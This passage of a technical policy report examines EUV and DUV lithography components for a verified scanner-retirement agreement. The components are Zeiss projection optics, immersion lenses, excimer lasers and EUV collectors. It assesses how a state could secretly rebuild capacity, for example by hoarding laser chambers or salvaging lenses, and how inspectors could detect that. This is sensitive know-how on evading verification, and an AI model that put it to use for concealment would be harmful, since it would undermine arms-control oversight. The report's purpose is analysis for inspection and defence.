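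The illuminator is the easier of the two modules to make. It contains two arrays of small mirrors, called facets, which the scanner tilts to choose the angles from which light strikes the reticle. The facets need the same kind of coating as the projection mirrors, but they do not form the image of the pattern, so errors in their shape mostly make the light uneven rather than blur the circuit. A state without illuminators would have a serious problem, but it would probably solve it sooner than a state without projection optics would.

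### One maker and probably one site

ASML writes in its 2025 annual report that the production capacity of Carl Zeiss SMT, Zeiss's semiconductor division, limits the number of lithography systems ASML can make. The two companies have an exclusive arrangement. ASML says that if Zeiss ended the relationship or could not produce optics for a prolonged period, ASML would "effectively cease to be able to conduct" its business.

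According to James, only Oberkochen and Wetzlar, both in Germany, can build the optical columns of ASML's scanners. Oberkochen is probably the only one that can build them for EUV. Zeiss describes Wetzlar as a production site for DUV optics, and the new factory there will have about 150 employees making DUV systems and other products, according to Zeiss (2024). The buildings for high-NA polishing, coating, measurement and assembly are all in Oberkochen. Inspectors could watch one town far more easily than a dispersed industry, but this concentration also means that a fire or an attack at Oberkochen could halt the world's supply of new EUV scanners even without an agreement.

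ASML plans to increase its output of low-NA machines by 30 per cent in 2027 and may add a further 30 per cent in 2028, as Gore-Langton reports in *ASML posts record quarter as AI demand outpaces expansion plans* (2026). That would mean about 85 machines in 2027 and 110 in 2028, each of which needs a set of optics. By October ASML was looking for ways to exceed these plans, according to Evertiq.

Zeiss's semiconductor head, Frank Rohmund, told Bloomberg he was confident the company could meet demand, according to Nieuws.nl's *Zeiss kan vraag aan* (2026). Zeiss is adding about 25,000 square metres at Oberkochen for production and related work, but the first rooms its staff moved into were offices (Zeiss, 2026). Money does not seem to be the constraint. James reports that at the end of 2025 ASML had €1.91 billion in loans outstanding to the Zeiss division and had paid it another €1.19 billion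 in advance for optics.

In an open rebuild with Germany's help, Zeiss would by a rough estimate need nearly five years to replace the destroyed optics of all 314 operating EUV scanners at 65 sets a year, or about three years at 110. The first replacements would arrive much sooner, because Zeiss always has unfinished sets in the factory. If a set takes nine months from blank to delivery, which is a guess, Zeiss has about 49 sets in progress at any time when it makes 65 a year. If the parties destroyed the mirrors in scanners and warehouses but not the unfinished ones in the factory, Zeiss would still have dozens of sets to complete.

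### How long the optics last and how many spares exist

EUV light slowly degrades the mirrors it falls on. It breaks up traces of oil and other hydrocarbons in the vacuum, which leaves a film of carbon, and it splits water vapour, which oxidises the surface. According to van Kampen, a film about five atomic layers thick lowers a mirror's reflectivity by 1 per cent, which over ten mirrors reduces the scanner's output by roughly 10 per cent. He expects the film to grow by 0.01 nm a day at a very low level of contamination. Five atomic layers are about 1 nm thick, so without countermeasures a scanner would lose a tenth of its output in little more than three months.

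ASML counters this by adding a little hydrogen to the vacuum. The EUV light turns some of it into a plasma, which removes carbon as methane and reverses the oxidation. In one experiment, a spot of carbon about 4 nm thick largely disappeared under EUV light and hydrogen. In 2016, the aim was for the mirrors to last for years. Dirty mirrors therefore do not count as destroyed in a retirement, since the owner can undo at least part of the damage by cleaning them.

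Shipment numbers give an idea of how long the optics last in practice. Zeiss had shipped more than 280 low-NA sets by June 2024. ASML's June 2026 list has 340 EUV scanners, including the 26 retired ones. Perhaps 100 of them arrived after June 2024, with 48 in 2025 and about 50 in the second half of 2024 and the first half of 2026 combined. So about 240 scanners had arrived by June 2024, when Zeiss had shipped more than 280 sets.

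About 20 of the roughly 40 remaining sets would have been in ASML's factory, because a scanner took about 22 weeks to build and Zeiss was supplying some 50 sets a year. More would have been in scanners that customers were still installing. That probably leaves between zero and about 20 spare and replacement sets. This estimate is rough, and a modest error in the number of scanners would change it a lot.

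Even so, it suggests that most sets last for many years. Migura counted 40 NXE:3400 scanners in the field in 2019. If the optics lasted only five years, all of those scanners and the older models would have needed a second set by mid-2024, and 20 sets would not have been enough. The estimate does not cover sets that Zeiss took back, repaired and returned. If Zeiss can strip a worn coating and apply a new one, some of the long life may be due to repair.

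It is unclear whether ASML's engineers ever replace a single projection mirror at a customer's factory. They would more likely exchange the complete optics and send the old ones to Oberkochen, because a newly installed mirror needs so much alignment. The collector, by contrast, is designed to be swapped by technicians in hours.

The 26 retired scanners are a more definite worry than the hypothetical spares. Some are probably early models with a smaller aperture, but unless someone has scrapped their optics, these scanners could contain more usable mirror sets than all the warehouses combined. Inspectors should ask for the serial number and location of every set Zeiss has shipped and compare the list with what they find. Because there are only a few hundred sets, all from one maker, inspectors could realistically account for all of them.

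### Whether measuring is harder than polishing

A state with enough money could buy a good deal of shaping equipment. Zeiss's factory in Wetzlar has ordered lens-making machines from two specialist firms, Satisloh and OptoTech, according to Evertiq. EUV mirrors need finer work than those machines do, and Zeiss may build its most accurate polishers itself, but a buyer could use the commercial machines as a starting point.

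There was no market for the measuring equipment, so Zeiss and ASML had to develop their own 150-ton chamber for measuring high-NA mirrors. In Zeiss's announcement, Peter Kürz, who heads the high-NA business, calls the chamber the most complex machine the company has ever produced.

Measurement also limits polishing, because a polisher cannot correct an error that the instrument does not show. The makers of the Hubble Space Telescope's main mirror polished it very accurately to the wrong shape because they had assembled one of their test instruments incorrectly. A secret workshop with excellent polishing machines and a slightly faulty interferometer would make the same mistake, and might discover it only after months of work, when the assembled optics produced a blurred image.

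Zeiss's progress with high-NA optics gives some support to this view. The buildings were under construction in November 2018, and Migura reported in June 2019 that mirror production had started. Mirror measurement was operating by June 2021. The first mirrors met their final specification a year later, according to Bihr and colleagues, and the first complete projection optics left Zeiss in July 2023. So the instruments took at least two years to set up, not counting their design, and the mirrors met their specification within about a year of the instruments working. Polishing was still not trivial during that year, and some of it had already been done while the instruments were being set up.

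For high-NA mirrors, the measuring equipment is probably harder to obtain than the polishing equipment. The case is weaker for low-NA mirrors. Zeiss was making these with errors below 50 pm before its 150-ton measuring machine was ready, so smaller instruments must be good enough. A newcomer could do without the large machine, but it would still have to build interferometers that few firms, if any, would sell it, and then check that they measured the surface accurately.

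Four years looks like the shortest plausible start-up time for a new mirror maker rather than a typical one. Zeiss needed about that long from starting on high-NA mirrors to shipping the first complete optics, and it had a finished design and more experience than anyone else. Its first low-NA optics took longer. Zeiss held its first EUV workshop in 1995, and the 0.33 NA optics date from 2012. A newcomer now knows that the design works and could make smaller mirrors than the high-NA ones, but it would be training its staff as it went.

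Inspectors can also use these findings to decide where to look. A large vacuum interferometer for aspheric mirrors has few lawful uses, unlike a precision polishing machine, so a state that builds such an interferometer should have to explain why. At Oberkochen, the measuring chambers deserve the same attention as the mirrors. If the parties destroyed every mirror but left the chambers in working order, Germany could resume production without repeating the slowest part of the work.

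### What is known about Changchun's mirrors

The Changchun Institute of Optics, Fine Mechanics and Physics, part of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, is the most obvious candidate to make EUV mirrors in China. It is not known how good its mirrors are, and the available evidence is indirect. Köhler's *Ist die Stellung von Zeiss auf dem Weltmarkt durch China gefährdet?* (2026) reports that a prototype EUV scanner in Shenzhen could generate EUV light but had not produced a working chip. Bad mirrors would explain that, but so would a weak light source or inaccurate stages. Köhler also reports that the engineers are using some old components, so the prototype's mirrors may not be Chinese.

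The first thing to check in a claim from Changchun is how many mirrors it covers, because a system with more mirrors needs more accurate ones to reach the same wavefront error. An imaginary test system with two mirrors and a wavefront error of 0.7 nm would be within a factor of three of the 0.27 nm a modern scanner needs. But each mirror would have a surface error of 0.7 / (2 × √2), or about 250 pm, which is the level of Zeiss's first demonstration scanner, and six such mirrors would have a wavefront error of 1.2 nm. Test systems also tend to print a tiny area, for which small mirrors are enough, and one good set is little evidence of how many the institute could make in a year.

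A complete six-mirror set with surface errors near 140 pm would be a much more serious sign, because Zeiss's development scanner worked with mirrors of that quality. Until inspectors can examine the institute's mirrors and interferometers, the parties would be wise to assume that China is already partway through its start-up time. An agreement that counted on at least four years from signing could badly overestimate the time left.

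## The projection lenses and excimer lasers of DUV scanners

China is further along with DUV scanners than with EUV ones, and Chinese chipmakers are already testing an immersion scanner made in Shanghai. Of the dozen or so major component groups in a DUV machine, China lags in two, the projection lens and the light source, according to TNW's *China's answer to ASML runs on Zeiss lenses, Financial Times reports*. An agreement would have to treat the two differently, because the lens normally stays in a scanner for the machine's whole life, while technicians repeatedly replace the main parts of the laser.

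### The design of an immersion lens

An immersion lens is a column of optical elements. Ohmura's *The optical design for microlithographic lenses* (2006) reports more than 20 in the lenses of the time, and ASML's *Lenses and mirrors* describes optics over 1.2 metres tall that weigh more than a ton.

Water limits the NA of these lenses to about 1.35. *Projection objective* (Dodoc, 2006), a Zeiss patent application, puts the practical maximum at about 95 per cent of the refractive index of the last medium above the wafer, because rays beyond that run too close to horizontal. Water has an index of 1.43, which gives a maximum of about 1.36. At an NA of 1.35, the outermost rays reach the wafer at about 70 degrees from the vertical.

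Collecting such steep rays over an image 26 mm wide takes very wide lenses. Converging lenses also bend the plane of sharp focus into a bowl. Designers usually flatten it with diverging lenses, but these spread the beam, so the lenses after them must be wider still. A concave mirror avoids this because it focuses light while curving the image the other way. Projection lenses with an NA above 1 therefore usually include at least two curved mirrors. Semiconductor Digest reports that mirrors were already needed at an NA of 1.2 to keep the number and width of the lens elements manageable, and that Zeiss drew on its aerospace work and its EUV test tools to make the mirrors accurately enough. *Performance of a 1.35NA ArF immersion lithography system for 40-nm applications* (de Klerk, Wagner and colleagues, 2007) describes ASML's XT:1900Gi, which has a lens of this type.

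### Glass, crystal and polishing

Designers have two practical lens materials at 193 nm, fused silica and calcium fluoride. Fused silica is a synthetic quartz glass that must be extremely pure, because traces of metal that would be harmless in a camera lens absorb ultraviolet light. Calcium fluoride is a crystal grown slowly from a melt. Dodoc describes it as expensive and scarce in pieces big enough for large lenses, but prefers it for the last lens above the water, where concentrated light would damage fused silica over the years. Its supply was an early concern. In Laser Focus World's *Materials challenge 193 nm optics*, David Shaver of MIT's Lincoln Laboratory said optical materials worried him most.

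A mirror only needs an accurate surface, but light passes through the full thickness of a lens, so the glass must also be uniform inside. Suppose a projection lens has 20 elements, each 40 mm thick, and the refractive index within each one varies by 0.0000001. Each element then changes the light's path by up to 4 nm. If the errors are independent, they combine to about 18 nm (√20 × 4), while the whole lens should have a wavefront error of around 1 nm. The maker therefore has to map the variations in each blank and polish the surfaces to cancel them.

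The surfaces themselves are more forgiving than those of EUV mirrors. A bump of height s on a mirror changes the light's path by 2s, but on fused silica with an index of 1.56 it changes the path by only 0.56s. Twenty elements have 40 surfaces. Allowing a wavefront error of one fiftieth of the wavelength, as in the EUV calculation, gives 193 / 50 ≈ 3.9 nm, and

3.9² = 40 × (0.56s)²
s = 3.9 / (0.56 × √40) ≈ 1.1 nm

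That is 20 times the 55 pm allowed for an EUV mirror. Commercial lenses need to be better than this because multipatterning leaves little room for error. For a wavefront error of 1 nm, s falls to about 0.28 nm, still five times the EUV figure. The calculation leaves out the mirrors in the column, and errors in the glass and mountings would use up part of the allowance.

Many of the surfaces are aspheric. Ulrich, Rostalski and Hudyma (2004), in *Development of dioptric projection lenses for deep ultraviolet lithography at Carl Zeiss*, show that aspheres shrink a lens without mirrors enough to make an NA of 0.90 feasible in production. However, aspheres are slower to polish, as with an EUV mirror.

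Every surface also needs an anti-reflective coating. Bare fused silica reflects nearly 5 per cent of the light at each surface, so 40 bare surfaces would transmit only about 14 per cent, and much of the rest would reflect around inside the column and fog the image. The coatings have to work for light arriving at steep angles as well as head-on, and withstand years of ultraviolet exposure.

### Correction in use and ageing

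A finished lens drifts out of adjustment during use because it absorbs a little of the light, warms up and distorts. The distortion depends on the pattern being printed and the angles of illumination. ASML says temperature changes of a few thousandths of a degree are enough to spoil chips. Thousands of actuators in its optics therefore shift and tilt individual elements to keep each one within a nanometre of its correct position.

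These actuators can correct some of the errors that arise when a team moves an old lens to another machine. But the team needs the electronics that drive the actuators and software that predicts how the lens will heat up. Without these, the lens may work well only at low power. The parties should not rely on this limit to prevent reuse, because a secret programme could expose wafers slowly.

Ultraviolet light also ages a lens permanently by making its fused silica slightly denser, which changes the refractive index. An early survey of 193 nm optics by Koichi Matsumoto, listed by SPIE, the optics society, treats this compaction as the likely limit on a lens's life. ASML does not seem to publish how often customers replace lenses, but the long service of old scanners suggests that compaction is slow and that the actuators can correct much of it.

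### Who can make one

Two companies are known to have made lenses with an NA of 1.35 for commercial scanners, Zeiss for ASML and Nikon for its own machines. Canon also makes lenses for its own scanners, but it sells no immersion models. Nikon now sells few immersion scanners. It sold 11 in its 2024 financial year and none in the first three quarters of the next, according to Tom's Hardware's *Shanghai Aishengna named as the maker of China's first domestic immersion DUV*. But it plans to deliver a new prototype to a major chipmaker by 2027, so it evidently still has people who can design and build the optics. Inspectors would therefore have to watch lens factories in Japan as well as Germany.

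ASML shipped 131 immersion scanners in 2025, according to Sterling's *China's chip tool push shows ASML caught in US-China squeeze*. Zeiss must therefore be making about that many lenses a year. If the world fleet is around 1,300 machines, Zeiss would need about ten years at that rate to replace every lens in an open rebuild, but less than a year to replace the first hundred.

A newcomer would have to wait much longer. According to ZEISS's *History of lithography optics*, Zeiss made its first series-produced 193 nm lens in 1998, its first immersion lens with mirrors in 2005, and the Starlith 1900i, the first immersion lens to resolve 38 nm, in 2007. Before those nine years, Zeiss had spent three decades making lithography lenses for longer wavelengths.

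China has been working on the same problem for a long time. *Optical coatings for projection objective immersion lithography* (Bi, Zhang and Shi, 2018) was funded by a national project whose number dates it to 2009. At least one of the three researchers was at the Changchun Institute, the most likely Chinese maker of EUV mirrors. *Optical design of high-numerical aperture lithographic lenses* (Xu, Pang and colleagues, 2016) presents a two-mirror lens with an NA of 1.35 and a calculated wavefront error below 1 nm, not counting the errors that real glass, polishing and mounting would add. China probably had a usable design by 2016, and the remaining difficulty is manufacturing it.

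Press reports link two Chinese suppliers to current machines. The Asset names Changchun Neopto Precision Optics as the maker of the projection optics in an immersion scanner from Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment (SMEE), China's longest-established lithography firm. It also credits the scanner jointly to AMEC, a company known for etching equipment, which is a reason for some caution about the details. The second supplier is Fujian Zhiqi Photonics, which the crystal producer Castech spun off in 2022. TNW reports that a fund backed by Huawei, the Chinese electronics company, bought 37 per cent of it for about $15 million in 2023. That price values the whole firm at about $40 million, while Zeiss's semiconductor division had sales of €4.1 billion in 2024. Fujian Zhiqi was therefore very small for such difficult work in 2023, though it may have received more money since.

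### Zeiss lenses in a Chinese scanner

In September 2026 the Financial Times reported that Yuliangsheng, the Shanghai firm that co-developed China's first advanced DUV scanner, uses projection lenses made by Zeiss. According to TNW, the newspaper's sources were two people familiar with the matter. Zeiss told the newspaper that it sells lithography optics only to ASML. Industry insiders said the lenses could be obtained on the secondary market in China, which would reconcile the two statements, though none seems to have described an actual purchase. TrendForce's *Huawei Reportedly Backs China's DUV Drive, with 12 Systems Targeted by End-2026* (2026) adds that Yuliangsheng is developing several prototypes, and that some rely on foreign parts, particularly lenses and light sources. Some of its machines may therefore have Chinese lenses.

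In July, The Information's *China Begins Mass Production of Homegrown DUV Chip Tools* cited two people familiar with the situation who said that a state-backed company in Shanghai was making immersion scanners. TrendForce's *China Reportedly Mass-Produces Immersion DUV Tools* (2026), which relies on a Tom's Hardware account of that story, says that most of the parts are Chinese but some critical ones come from Japan. Reuters' summary of the story, *China begins making homegrown DUV chipmaking tools, The Information reports*, does not mention Japanese parts. Neither does Potkin's *China starts production of home-grown immersion DUV chipmaking tools*, which cites a separate source who named the manufacturer as Shanghai Aishengna.

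In its article on the naming of Aishengna, Tom's Hardware wrote that nobody knew what Japanese equipment, if any, was inside the machines, but its later article says that many of the critical components come from Japan. The Japanese claim seems to go back to a single report, whose "some" became "many" when it was repeated. The Zeiss claim is better supported because it specifies the part and the maker, and the newspaper asked Zeiss about it.

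Both claims could be true. The Japanese firm Gigaphoton is one of the two main makers of DUV lasers, so it would be natural for a scanner to combine a German lens with a Japanese laser, although none of these accounts identifies the Japanese parts. The machines may also differ from each other. Yuliangsheng expects to produce 12 by the end of 2026, while Aishengna reportedly plans to make about five in 2026 and 20 in 2027. Potkin's source said that Aishengna had taken in teams from Yuliangsheng and SMEE, and company records show Aishengna and Yuliangsheng at the same address, so the two figures may include some of the same machines. Either number is small enough for the secondary market to supply the lenses.

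If the leading Chinese scanner still uses Zeiss lenses some 17 years after the national project began, Chinese firms probably cannot yet make good lenses in useful numbers. The use of Zeiss lenses would not prove this, because engineers developing a scanner might prefer a lens they know to be good, so that any fault in the image must come from some other part of the machine. But Yuliangsheng's customers already worry about depending on foreign suppliers, so a Chinese lens of similar quality would be very attractive to them.

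### Salvaged lenses after a retirement

If the Zeiss report is right, engineers have fitted a lens from one company's scanner into a scanner designed by another. A list of interchangeable modules must therefore cover other companies' scanners as well as ASML's. If the parties destroyed the stages and electronics of an NXT:1980i but left its lens intact, the owner might never repair that machine but could put the lens in a new scanner with Chinese stages.

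The lenses in China's roughly 343 immersion scanners would be enough to equip 20 new scanners a year for 17 years. At present, taking a lens usually means giving up a working scanner, so the trade in lenses is limited to those from idle or broken machines. A careless retirement that left the lenses intact would remove that limit, because hundreds of them would have no other use.

The supply also extends beyond China. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese fabs are reportedly upgrading older ASML DUV lithography chipmaking machines* describes a market in optical elements, stages and sensors, some of them from scanners dismantled abroad. Independent engineers, including former lithography specialists, install and calibrate the parts. A state planning a secret rebuild could hire engineers who have already done similar work. Inspectors would need to trace the lenses of immersion scanners in every country,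 both scrapped and running. Zeiss's delivery records would be the natural place to start.

### How an excimer laser makes its light

The light for all these lenses comes from an argon-fluoride (ArF) excimer laser. Its chamber holds mostly neon, with a few per cent of argon and a trace of fluorine, at several times atmospheric pressure. A pulse of well over 10,000 volts between two long electrodes sends a discharge through the gas. Argon and fluorine do not normally combine, but in the discharge they form a short-lived energetic molecule. When the molecule releases its energy as 193 nm light, it falls apart. Almost no molecules remain in a low-energy state to absorb the light, so the gas amplifies the light easily.

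The used gas has to leave the space between the electrodes before the next pulse. At 6,000 pulses a second, it has about 0.17 milliseconds to do so. If the discharge is 5 mm wide, the gas must move at at least 30 metres a second, so a fan inside the chamber circulates it past a cooler.

The gas emits light in a band of wavelengths about 0.5 nm wide, which is far too wide for the lens because fused silica bends each wavelength slightly differently. A simple fused-silica lens with a focal length of 100 mm would focus the two ends of that band about 0.14 mm apart, but the image on the wafer stays sharp over a depth of only about 100 nm. Narrowing the band to 0.0003 nm reduces the gap to roughly 80 nm.

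A line-narrowing module narrows the laser's range of wavelengths. Prisms widen the beam and spread it over a grating, a finely ruled mirror that reflects each wavelength at a slightly different angle. Only a very narrow band returns straight into the chamber for further amplification. Narrowing the beam's spectrum loses a lot of energy. An early design used etalons, filters made of two parallel reflecting surfaces. According to *A 193 nm deep UV lithography system*, one etalon halved its pulse energy from about 400 millijoules, and two cut it to about 15 per cent.

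Modern lasers recover the energy with a second chamber. The first chamber produces a weak pulse with a very narrow band, and the second amplifies it without widening the band much. The delay between the two discharges must be accurate to within a few billionths of a second, or the weak pulse arrives when the second chamber cannot amplify it.

### Why the laser wears out and the lens does not

The discharge and the fluorine slowly erode the electrodes. As the gap between them changes shape, the discharge becomes uneven and the pulses less stable. This erosion also leaves metal fluoride dust, which settles on the windows. Technicians therefore replace a chamber after a set number of pulses, before the laser spoils wafers.

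A laser chamber lasts for tens of billions of pulses. A laser that fires 6,000 times a second for a third of each day makes about 63 billion pulses a year, so a chamber good for 30 billion would last around six months.

The optics in the laser also wear out. ZEISS's *Shorter, finer, more precise* attributes this to the light's high energy density, which degrades the materials, and the company has developed more resistant prisms, beam splitters and coatings for laser makers. The light puts less strain on most of the projection lens because it is spread over a larger area. As a rough comparison, a 10-millijoule pulse in a beam of 0.4 square centimetres delivers 25 millijoules per square centimetre. Spread over a lens with a lit area 20 cm across, the whole pulse would deliver about 0.03 millijoules per square centimetre, some 800 times less. The actual difference is larger because much of the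 light never reaches the lens. The beam becomes narrow again only near the wafer, which is why designers use calcium fluoride there.

### Laser makers, power and pulse rate

Cymer's and Gigaphoton's lasers for immersion scanners fire 6,000 pulses a second and deliver roughly 60 to 120 watts, depending on the model, or 10 to 20 millijoules per pulse. Buyers can choose between the two makers, but the firms may share suppliers. Zeiss delivered its first laser module to Cymer in 2000, and Zeiss's *Semiconductor Manufacturing Optics* lists calcium fluoride components and bandwidth-narrowing modules for excimer lasers among the company's products. Inspectors at Zeiss could therefore see part of the laser supply chain too.

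China's main developer of excimer lasers is Beijing RSLaser, in which Huawei's investment arm has a stake. RSLaser shipped the country's first high-power excimer laser in 2018. Its ArF prototype fires 4,000 pulses a second and is for scanners that make 90 nm and 65 nm chips, according to Tom's Hardware's article on Aishengna. At 10 millijoules per pulse, it would deliver 40 watts, two thirds of the power of the weakest current immersion lasers. RSLaser may have a better model. According to a post on the Chinese finance site East Money, cited by TrendForce, SMEE's 28 nm immersion scanner uses a high-energy laser from RSLaser and is in the last stage of customer testing.

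For a secret programme, instability is a worse problem than low power. Each point on the wafer receives light from only a few dozen pulses, so a few weak pulses change the width of the printed lines. A drift in wavelength puts the image out of focus. Lin Qingyuan, an analyst at the research firm Bernstein, told the Financial Times that building a light source is easy but keeping it very stable at such high power is difficult. But a team that prints few wafers can discard the bad ones, so RSLaser's existing technology might be good enough for a secret programme long before it meets a commercial factory's requirements.

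Controls on the gases would add little. Before 2022, two firms in Ukraine made about half of the world's chip-grade neon, and Russia's invasion caused a severe shortage. Since then, laser makers have cut neon use and chipmakers have recycled more. Neon is a by-product of the large plants that separate air for steelworks, and China has many of these. Fluorine is dangerous to handle but is a common industrial chemical, and each chamber fill needs very little.

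### Why the lens is the better target

Frequent replacement leaves a large stock of laser parts in circulation. Suppose all 343 immersion scanners in China are running, each with two chambers that last six months. They would use almost 1,400 chambers a year. If the state hid three months' supply, it would have about 340 chambers, enough to run ten rebuilt scanners at full speed for more than eight years. At a tenth of that speed, the chambers could last for decades, though seals and other parts would eventually fail from age.

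The same state would need to hide only ten lenses to match those chambers, but lenses are much harder to obtain because they rarely fail, so few spares are in circulation. China's experience suggests that a newcomer also needs longer to develop the lens than the laser. RSLaser has at least shipped lasers for older scanners, while Yuliangsheng apparently still depends on Zeiss.

Destroying the lasers as well would be cheap, and would give some protection if the parties had missed a store of lenses. But a laser is a separate unit beside the scanner, linked to it only by a beam tube and control cables, so a replacement from either maker is fairly easy to connect. An agreement that destroyed the lasers and spared the lenses would therefore disable the scanner only until the owner received a new laser.

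### Dry DUV machines

Dry scanners have air between the last lens and the wafer, which limits their NA to less than 1. Zeiss gives a resolution of 55 nm for its dry ArF lens, the Starlith 1460, and 80 nm for its best krypton-fluoride (KrF) lens, which uses 248 nm light. Factories typically use KrF machines for 130 to 180 nm chips, dry ArF for 65 to 130 nm and immersion for 7 to 45 nm, according to TrendForce (2025). These ranges are for the finest layers, and dry scanners also print the coarser layers of advanced chips.

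More firms can make dry machines than immersion ones. Nikon and Canon both sell them, and SMEE's most advanced product in regular sale is a dry ArF scanner for 90 nm chips. In City News Service's *Chip Firms Signal 'Localized Supply Chain' at SEMICON China 2026* (2026), SMEE staff claim that its lithography technology is entirely in-house and in mass production. CSIS's *Breakthroughs or Boasts?* puts SMEE's market share at only 4 per cent even in i-line machines, an older type that uses 365 nm light from a mercury lamp. Still, China seems able to replace a dry lens of modest quality without outside help, so destroying dry lenses would gain less time than destroying immersion ones. It would also disrupt production of chips for cars, appliances and power supplies, which have little to do with AI.

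Dry ArF scanners still pose some risk. Two rounds of line-splitting turn a pattern of lines 110 nm apart into one with lines 27.5 nm apart, which is finer than the tightest wires on a 7 nm chip. But errors in alignment and line spacing would ruin many of the chips. Some newer dry machines have the same accurate stages as immersion scanners, so the parties would have to judge those models separately.

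If dry scanners stay in lawful use, a legal trade in ArF lasers and chambers will continue, and a state could divert some of them to rebuilt immersion scanners. Dry lenses do not create the same danger because they cannot replace immersion lenses. They are designed to work in air, and with a film of water beneath them they would give a badly blurred image and still have an NA below 1.

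## The EUV light source and its collector mirror

Like an excimer laser, the light source of an EUV scanner contains parts that wear out quickly. One is the collector, the large curved mirror facing the plasma, which chip factories replace within months. The laser that heats the tin and the vacuum vessel in which the tin explodes last longer. But a state that lost its sources could build a much weaker substitute and print more slowly, an option it lacks with projection mirrors.

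### From molten tin to EUV light

Inside the droplet generator, gas pressure pushes molten tin through a filter and a fine nozzle. Vibrations break the jet into tiny droplets, which merge into larger ones in flight. *EUV Source for Lithography in HVM* (Fomenkov, 2019) describes an ASML source whose droplets are 27 micrometres across, about a third of the width of a human hair, and travel at 80 metres a second. At 50,000 droplets a second (the newest sources produce 60,000), they are 1.6 mm apart. They cannot be much closer, because each droplet's explosion deforms the droplets behind it.

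A carbon-dioxide laser with a wavelength of 10.6 micrometres fires two pulses at each tin droplet. The first, a weak pre-pulse, spreads the droplet into a target about 400 micrometres wide. The main pulse is equally wide, so most of it hits tin. Without the pre-pulse, the droplet would cover less than half a per cent of the main beam's area. The main pulse strips many electrons from the tin atoms, and the resulting ions emit strongly around 13.5 nm, where mirrors of molybdenum and silicon reflect best.

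The plasma also throws out fast ions, vapour and specks of tin. ASML fills the vessel with hydrogen at about a thousandth of atmospheric pressure, which slows the ions and carries tin away from the collector. Single hydrogen atoms also react with some of the tin that settles on the collector to form tin hydride, a gas that pumps extract.

The collector is shaped like part of an ellipsoid, which reflects all light from one focus to the other. The plasma is at the first focus. The second, called the intermediate focus, is at the opening into the scanner.

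ASML develops these sources in San Diego, at the former Cymer, using lasers from Trumpf and collectors from Zeiss. Gigaphoton, a Japanese maker of excimer lasers, has developed a competing tin source. Mizoguchi (2022) reports that this source ran for long periods at over 270 watts, and that Gigaphoton and Mitsubishi Electric had demonstrated a drive laser of more than 25 kW. Gigaphoton has no obvious customer for a full-size source because ASML makes its own, but a count of possible makers should include both Japanese firms.

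### How much laser power becomes usable light

Conversion efficiency is the share of the laser's power that the plasma turns into usable EUV light. Engineers count only light within a band 2 per cent wide around 13.5 nm, because the mirrors reflect little else, and only the half of it that leaves the plasma on the collector's side. Fomenkov's figures for a 250-watt source allow a rough calculation:

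- Laser power reaching the tin: 21,500 W
- After conversion at 6 per cent: 21,500 × 0.06 = 1,290 W
- After a collector that reflects 41 per cent: 1,290 × 0.41 ≈ 529 W
- After a 10 per cent reserve for keeping the dose steady: 529 × 0.9 ≈ 476 W

The source delivers only 250 W, so further losses take nearly half of what remains. Some light misses the collector, and the hydrogen absorbs some. About 1.2 per cent of the laser power, or 19 per cent of the EUV light from the plasma, enters the scanner. *Tin Mitigation in EUV Sources*, by Panici and Ruzic, reports that only about 1 per cent of the light entering the scanner reaches the wafer. A laser of more than 20 kW therefore puts about 2.5 W on the wafer.

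The first prototype source delivered one watt in 2010, according to ASML's *Our business strategy*. Van Gerven (2026) reports in *ASML hits 1,000 W in EUV source proof of concept* that the company's most powerful industrial source now delivers 600 W and supplies high-NA scanners. The newest low-NA model, the NXE:3800E, has a source of over 500 W. In *High-power EUV light sources (>500w) for high throughput*, Hummler, Zhu and colleagues (2024) attribute the increase to a stronger laser and improvements in the droplet generator, collector and plasma control.

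In April 2025 ASML demonstrated a 1,000 W EUV source that fires three laser pulses at each of 100,000 droplets a second. According to Tom's Hardware's *ASML makes breakthrough in EUV chipmaking tech*, the first two pulses come from a 1-micrometre laser and prepare the droplet, and the third comes from the carbon-dioxide laser and heats it. ASML expects the source to be ready for factories by 2030.

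heise online's *EUV Lithography* reports that the low-NA and high-NA sources are largely identical apart from their orientation, so an inventory should not treat each scanner model's source as unique. Newer collectors can also increase the throughput of older machines. *EUV Industrialization* (Maas, Lercel and colleagues, 2023) reports that an NXE:3600D specified at 160 wafers an hour reached 185 in ASML's factory with a more reflective collector.

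### What the collector is

The collector for ASML's NXE:3100 development scanner was more than 660 mm across and 150 mm deep, and weighed about 50 kg, according to Feigl, who worked on the coating at the Fraunhofer institute in Jena. Light from the plasma hits the middle of the mirror almost head-on and the edge at a slant, so the coating's layers must vary in thickness from the middle to the edge. Their thickness must be accurate to 0.015 nm at every point, which is about as strict as the tolerance for a projection mirror. The finished collector reflected between 57 and 65 per cent of the light, with the lower values near the edge.

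The collector's shape is much easier to make, because the mirror only has to get the light through an opening a few millimetres wide. A slope error of 0.1 milliradian would do little harm, moving the light by only 0.2 mm over a distance of one metre. That error is a million times larger than the tilt allowed for a high-NA projection mirror. The surface still has to be very smooth, since roughness scatters EUV light. In current designs it also needs a fine grating that diverts the laser's infrared light away from the scanner.

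More firms can make collectors than projection optics. Fraunhofer researchers founded optiX fab in 2013 to sell EUV mirrors, including collectors. By 2023 it had delivered more than 23,000 EUV and X-ray mirrors of all kinds, according to Feigl (2023). According to the Swiss machine builder Bühler, optiX fab coats EUV mirrors in 12-ton machines that knock atoms off a block of material and deposit them on the mirror. A machine of that size would fit in an ordinary workshop.

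### How fast tin wears it out

A collector loses reflectivity when fast ions roughen its layers or lodge in them, or when tin settles on top and absorbs the light. Panici and Ruzic attribute most of the remaining wear to larger specks of tin, some from nearby walls, because the hydrogen is too light to stop them.

Engineers measure wear as the percentage of reflectivity lost per billion pulses. Fomenkov's figures cover several generations of scanner:

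| Scanner | Source power | Loss per billion pulses | Time for a collector swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| NXE:3300B | 80 W | 0.6% | 120 hours |
| NXE:3350B | 125 W | 0.4% | 50 hours |
| NXE:3400B | 250 W | 0.15% | 28 hours |
| NXE:3400C | over 250 W | not listed | under 8 hours |

The last improvement in swap time came from a modular vessel with a separate door for the collector. The vessel also lets the laser restart without manual beam adjustment.

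The newest published rate from the field appears to date from 2021. Chen, in *ASML H2 2021 EUV update at SPIE*, summarises an ASML conference talk that gave a loss of 10 per cent after 200 billion pulses, or 0.05 per cent per billion. For a source that never stops, the arithmetic is:

50,000 pulses × 86,400 seconds = 4.32 billion pulses a day
4.32 × 0.05% ≈ 0.22% lost a day

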